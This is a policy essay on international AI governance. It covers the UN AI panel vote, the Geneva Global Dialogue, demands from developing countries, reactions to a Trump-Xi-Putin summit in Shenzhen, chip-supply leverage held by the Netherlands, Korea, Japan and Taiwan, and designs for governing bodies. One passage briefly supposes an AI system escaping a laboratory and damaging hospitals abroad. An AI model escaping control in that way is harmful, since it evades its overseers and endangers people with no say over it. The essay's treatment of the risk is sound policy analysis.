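The consensus ended when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's experts. The vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2, according to the UN meeting record, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, asked for rules that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries" and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Guterres said the panel would let all states "engage on an equal footing" whatever their level of technology, according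 to Newsday.

China voted for the panel, which required no concession because the panel cannot inspect laboratories or limit models. The panel may still help smaller governments. Much of what they know about the most capable systems comes from the companies that build them, and they cannot judge a great-power deal on AI dangers unless they can judge the dangers.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting, a choice that Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets as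 an effort to move the discussion away from the Western governments that usually dominate such meetings.

The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting at which senior diplomats asked how the two bodies could be effective and credible as well as inclusive. The Geneva meeting was inclusive, but its main product was a summary by the chairs. The recurring themes that CADE lists are unequal access to AI, skills and infrastructure; human rights; the protection of children; and international cooperation. The list does not include loss of control. Many of the governments present probably feared being left without AI more than being harmed by it.

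### What developing countries have asked for

India made access the theme of its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit in the Bletchley series held in a developing country. About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States could accept the declaration because it gave no one else a say over American companies.

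African governments have focused on who writes the rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) cites a 2022 African Union declaration demanding that Africans set out their own ethics, policies and accountability frameworks for AI. In 2024 the Union called for global mechanisms that "reflect the perspectives of the Global South" and adopted a continental strategy that treats AI mainly as a means of development.

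In Latin America, about twenty governments meeting in Santiago in October 2023 asked for a stronger regional voice and for AI that suits local languages and cultures. Brazil used its BRICS chairmanship to obtain a leaders' statement in July 2025 that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. China and Russia also signed it, so a government can favour the UN and still expect to be one of the powers managing AI.

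Smaller Asian states have preferred to keep several partners. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has separate understandings on AI with the United States, China and India, and Turbov describes its approach as "participation without adoption". In 2024, Singapore and Rwanda published a playbook in which small states share ways of coping with shortages of skilled people and computing power.

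Many of the same governments want stricter rules on military AI than the great powers do. In February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states meeting in Costa Rica called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In late 2025, Mexico led a General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, and the United States and Russia voted against. Smaller states tend to ask for easier access to civilian AI and stricter rules on its military uses, while the United States has restricted foreign access to chips and models and resisted binding rules on weapons.

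### Carney at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that middle powers, the states below the first rank that can still affect outcomes, should act together. Trump was then threatening European countries with tariffs over Greenland, and Carney said that the old rules-based order was not coming back. "If we're not at the table, we're on the menu," he said. He argued that a government bargaining alone with a much stronger one accepts what it is offered and competes with its neighbours to be the most accommodating.

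Carney wanted different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the strongest states and the largest cloud-computing companies. He did not say what rules such a coalition would seek. Limiting it to like-minded democracies would leave out many countries that have asked for a voice at the UN.

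Political scientists call this kind of strategy soft balancing, in which weaker states restrain a stronger one through institutions and diplomacy instead of arms. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) argues that smaller states now have more room for it than in earlier periods of great-power rivalry. It accepts that a radical breakthrough monopolised by one power or coalition could change this, but considers that unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads quickly. This argument has some force for published AI models, since the best open ones trail the leaders by only months. It is weaker for models that companies keep to themselves, because outsiders cannot copy or test them.

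### Reactions to Shenzhen

Governments worried about the November meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin well before it produced a text. Japan Today's *Japan worries U.S., China, Russia could cozy up at 3-way summit* (2026) reports that Tokyo had already raised its concerns with Washington. One diplomatic source said it would threaten Japan if the three countries acted like leaders of the international community, and some analysts spoke of a new Yalta.

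On the evening of the summit, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, telephoned Trump to affirm the alliance. *Japan Wary of U.S., Russia, China Holding Regular Summits* (2026) quotes a Japanese official who was relieved that "nothing major was decided". The government still feared that the United States, Russia and China would begin to meet regularly. Bull would have recognised this concern, since regular meetings can become an institution even if each one produces little.

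Ukraine had more at stake, and President Volodymyr Zelensky warned of a "second Yalta" before the Shenzhen meeting. UNN's *Троє за столом переговорів* (2026), a Ukrainian report, notes that the declaration left out Ukraine and that Kyiv insists on taking part in future talks. A few hours after the meeting, 40 countries that support Ukraine met in Berlin, 26 of them represented by a head of state or government. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Merz lästert über „Bildtermin“ von Trump, Putin und Xi* reports that German officials had chosen the date so that Europe could respond quickly and together. Chancellor Friedrich Merz dismissed Shenzhen as mainly a photo opportunity and said that a Yalta format would not bring peace. The Europeans asked for a seat in the negotiations between Russia and Ukraine. Washington and Kyiv supported them, while Moscow gave mixed signals.

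Putin gave a different reason from Trump's for the three powers' special responsibility. He traced it to their victory in the Second World War, although Britain and France, which were also on the winning side and hold permanent seats on the Security Council, were not present.

Analysts disagreed about how much the United States, China and Russia could impose on smaller states. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, pointed to the attack on international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," he told Renshaw and Hunnicutt. Croucher likewise thinks the leaders agree mainly that they should not have to answer to courts or to states without a veto. Wählisch and Wolff (2026), in *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield*, find that the feared division into spheres of influence did not happen and that the three made few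 concrete commitments.

In *The Trump-Xi-Putin Summit Has Exposed the Weakness of the Great Powers* (2026), translated by Watching America, the Austrian commentator Eric Frey points out that Trump and Putin are both stuck in unwinnable wars with middle powers. He argues that the world suffers less from the dominance of the strong than from the lack of any responsible power able to keep order.

Frey's argument fits wars better than AI. Washington and Beijing cannot make Iran or Ukraine give in, but the leading AI companies are under their jurisdiction, and the two governments can block any serious limit on those companies by refusing it. The reactions to Shenzhen were barely about AI, which was not in the declaration, but they show how governments are likely to receive an AI deal made the same way by the same leaders.

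### The old complaints applied to AI

Smaller states can object that they are exposed to the risks of advanced AI but have no say in decisions about them. An AI system that escapes from a laboratory in California could run on servers in Malaysia and damage hospitals in Kenya. Malaysians and Kenyans do not elect the officials who supervise the laboratory or own shares in the company. Smaller states made a similar complaint about consent at San Francisco in 1945, but they could choose whether to join the United Nations, and no state can opt out of an AI accident.

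The best reply to smaller states that want a say is that a large group would be too slow. UN members promised the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, and the first Dialogue met 21 months later. If open models match a dangerous capability within three to seven months, nearly 200 governments could not negotiate a response in time. This is a strong case for letting a few governments act in an emergency, but a weaker one for letting them decide alone what counts as an emergency, because other governments can help set that threshold in advance.

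Governments also suspect that safety rules will preserve the leaders' advantage. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations but let people keep using existing models. India's government has arranged access to about 38,000 AI processors for its researchers and start-ups. If they all matched Nvidia's H100 chips and ran in one cluster at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a training run would reach the limit in about 18 hours. It would take longer in practice because India's processors are of several types and in many places. Under the treaty, India would give up training a model as capable as those that American companies had already built and could still sell to it.

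Defenders of a limit can answer that it would mostly restrict the countries that lead in AI. Very few countries have companies that train models near the frontier, so most governments would give up nothing they now have, while American and Chinese companies would have to stop their largest projects. This argument is convincing for most of Africa and Latin America today, but not for India, and it will convince fewer governments as training becomes cheaper.

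A fairer bargain would guarantee access to AI, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised help with nuclear energy. The proposed AI treaty does offer states access to AI infrastructure, but they would have to trust that promise, and the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed how quickly Washington can cut off foreign users.

Finally, the great powers may exempt themselves from the limits they agree on. Washington and Beijing could agree to keep hacking tools from criminals while continuing to build better ones for their own intelligence services. The vote on Mexico's resolution gives smaller states reason to expect this.

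Outsiders may still benefit from an arrangement that exempts the great powers' own governments. A Kenyan hospital is safer if fewer criminals can use a powerful hacking model, even if the American and Chinese governments keep theirs. A warning channel between the two governments is even easier to accept, because it requires nothing of Kenya and may prevent a war that would ruin its trade. These benefits justify the powers in making rules for themselves and their own companies, but not in telling Kenya which models it may use while they remain free to attack its networks. To justify that, the powers would need to offer some restraint of their own, as they did, at least on paper, in the disarmament clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

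### Who makes the chips

Some smaller states have leverage because their companies supply what advanced AI chips depend on. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron, make the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon, and much of the chipmaking equipment.

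A deal between Washington and Beijing would need these countries to count new chips where they are made. Counting memory stacks could provide a second check. Each H100 uses five stacks, so if the million or so chips that researchers think they might be unable to trace were all H100s, they would have needed about five million. Inspectors could use memory makers' sales records to check whether anyone had bought that many for chips missing from the processor count. This would be much harder without Korean cooperation.

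The two powers would also need help to put pressure on a country that refused to join. A chip embargo would fail if Taiwan kept delivering. It would also work slowly. If a country's stock of AI chips had been doubling every year, and foreign suppliers stopped while it could make none itself, it would have half the computing power it would otherwise have had after one year and a quarter after two. But it would keep every chip it already owned, so the embargo would not reduce what it could already do.

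These states have already used their position, mostly at American request. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and in 2023 both the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of other chip-making equipment. In December 2025 the United States started Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined during the New Delhi summit.

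The suppliers would find it much harder to put pressure on Washington. ASML's machines contain a light source made in California, which gives American officials legal grounds to restrict their export. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence.

Putting pressure on China is also risky for smaller states. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant, European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

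Taiwan's position is the most awkward. It may be the most important of these suppliers, but it has no seat at the UN, and Beijing regards it as a province of China. A US-Chinese agreement could depend on records from TSMC without Taiwan being able to sign it. The simplest solution would be for TSMC to supply the records under contract, though Taiwan would then be helping to carry out an agreement on which it had no vote.

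The suppliers' influence will not last indefinitely. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, though it had not yet made working chips. TSMC is also building factories in Arizona. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would therefore do better to ask for a place in an agreement soon, and they would get better terms by negotiating together.

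### A small core that reports to the UN

In the oldest design, a few powers write an agreement and then send it to everyone else. The two superpowers did this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Haass and Kupchan's concert of six would also leave binding decisions to the UN. The small group can move quickly and keep technical secrets, but the other members give up their role in writing the agreement.

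How much smaller states give up depends on when they see the great powers' draft. Non-nuclear states had almost ten months to press for changes to the superpowers' draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they used that time to get the disarmament clause added. But delegates at the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit saw a finished text on the last night. Washington and Beijing could circulate a draft list of reportable AI incidents several months before adopting it, and would lose little by doing so.

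Smaller states' approval gives them influence only if the great powers want it. The United States voted against a panel that only writes reports. A General Assembly resolution on AI would not bind the United States, which could veto a binding one in the Security Council.

### Permanent and rotating seats

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has 35 members, none with a veto. Thirteen hold seats because they are advanced in nuclear technology, some of them as the leading country in their region, and the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Producing nuclear raw materials also counts towards the 13 seats, so a country without nuclear weapons can qualify for one.

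An AI board on this model could give lasting seats to countries that make chips and chip-making machines, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, as well as those that train leading models. But the other members could then outvote the great powers, which would also have to share sensitive findings with more governments.

Elected members would gain a real vote, but with about 180 member countries and 11 elected seats falling vacant each year, a country outside the 13 would serve roughly once in 15 years if the seats rotated evenly. Delegates from small countries might leave just as they had learned the subject. A board also cannot enforce its findings, as North Korea's case showed, so an AI board would still rely on the strongest states to act on a breach.

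### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers could also write rules without waiting for Washington or Beijing. Carney's approach suggests this, as does the proposal that Britain, France or the European Union start an open coalition to deter dangerous AI projects. Its members would at least consent to the rules, having written them themselves.

Smaller states would give up direct control over the laboratories that matter most. The European Union has some influence over them because, since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, including American companies. But the most dangerous model may be one that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where its customers' governments have little influence.

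A coalition would also depend on its members' resolve. South Korea or Japan might readily sign a declaration but hesitate to withhold memory chips or chemicals from the ally that protects it. Poorer countries could still be excluded and have to bargain with two groups of rule-makers instead of one. France showed a modest way to avoid this when it chaired the G7 in 2026 and included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the discussions on AI, though only as guests.

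### Governance without a core

Turbov thinks the search for a core is a mistake. Turbov's project compared 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the UN, the African Union, ASEAN, NATO and the G20, and found that the bodies were converging on what AI governance should achieve, though they disagreed about methods. APEC economies try to keep AI accountable by having officials approve its use in advance. ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov argues that governments should ask whether another country's rules give equivalent protection, rather than whether they look the same.

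This design requires the least surrender of sovereignty. It also has no single point of failure, since regional bodies can keep working when Washington and Beijing are not speaking. It suits problems each country can handle within its own borders, such as unfair automated decisions or the misuse of personal data.

This approach gives up the ability to stop anyone. The documents agree on broad aims, which governments often accept because they require little of them. If an American or Chinese company were about to start a training run that experts considered dangerous, equivalent standards in Jakarta and Addis Ababa would not prevent it. Turbov replies that powerful AI is starting to run on ordinary hardware, so the threats are spreading beyond the reach of any bilateral arrangement. That is a good reason to strengthen defences in every country, but not to leave the largest laboratories without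 limits in the meantime.
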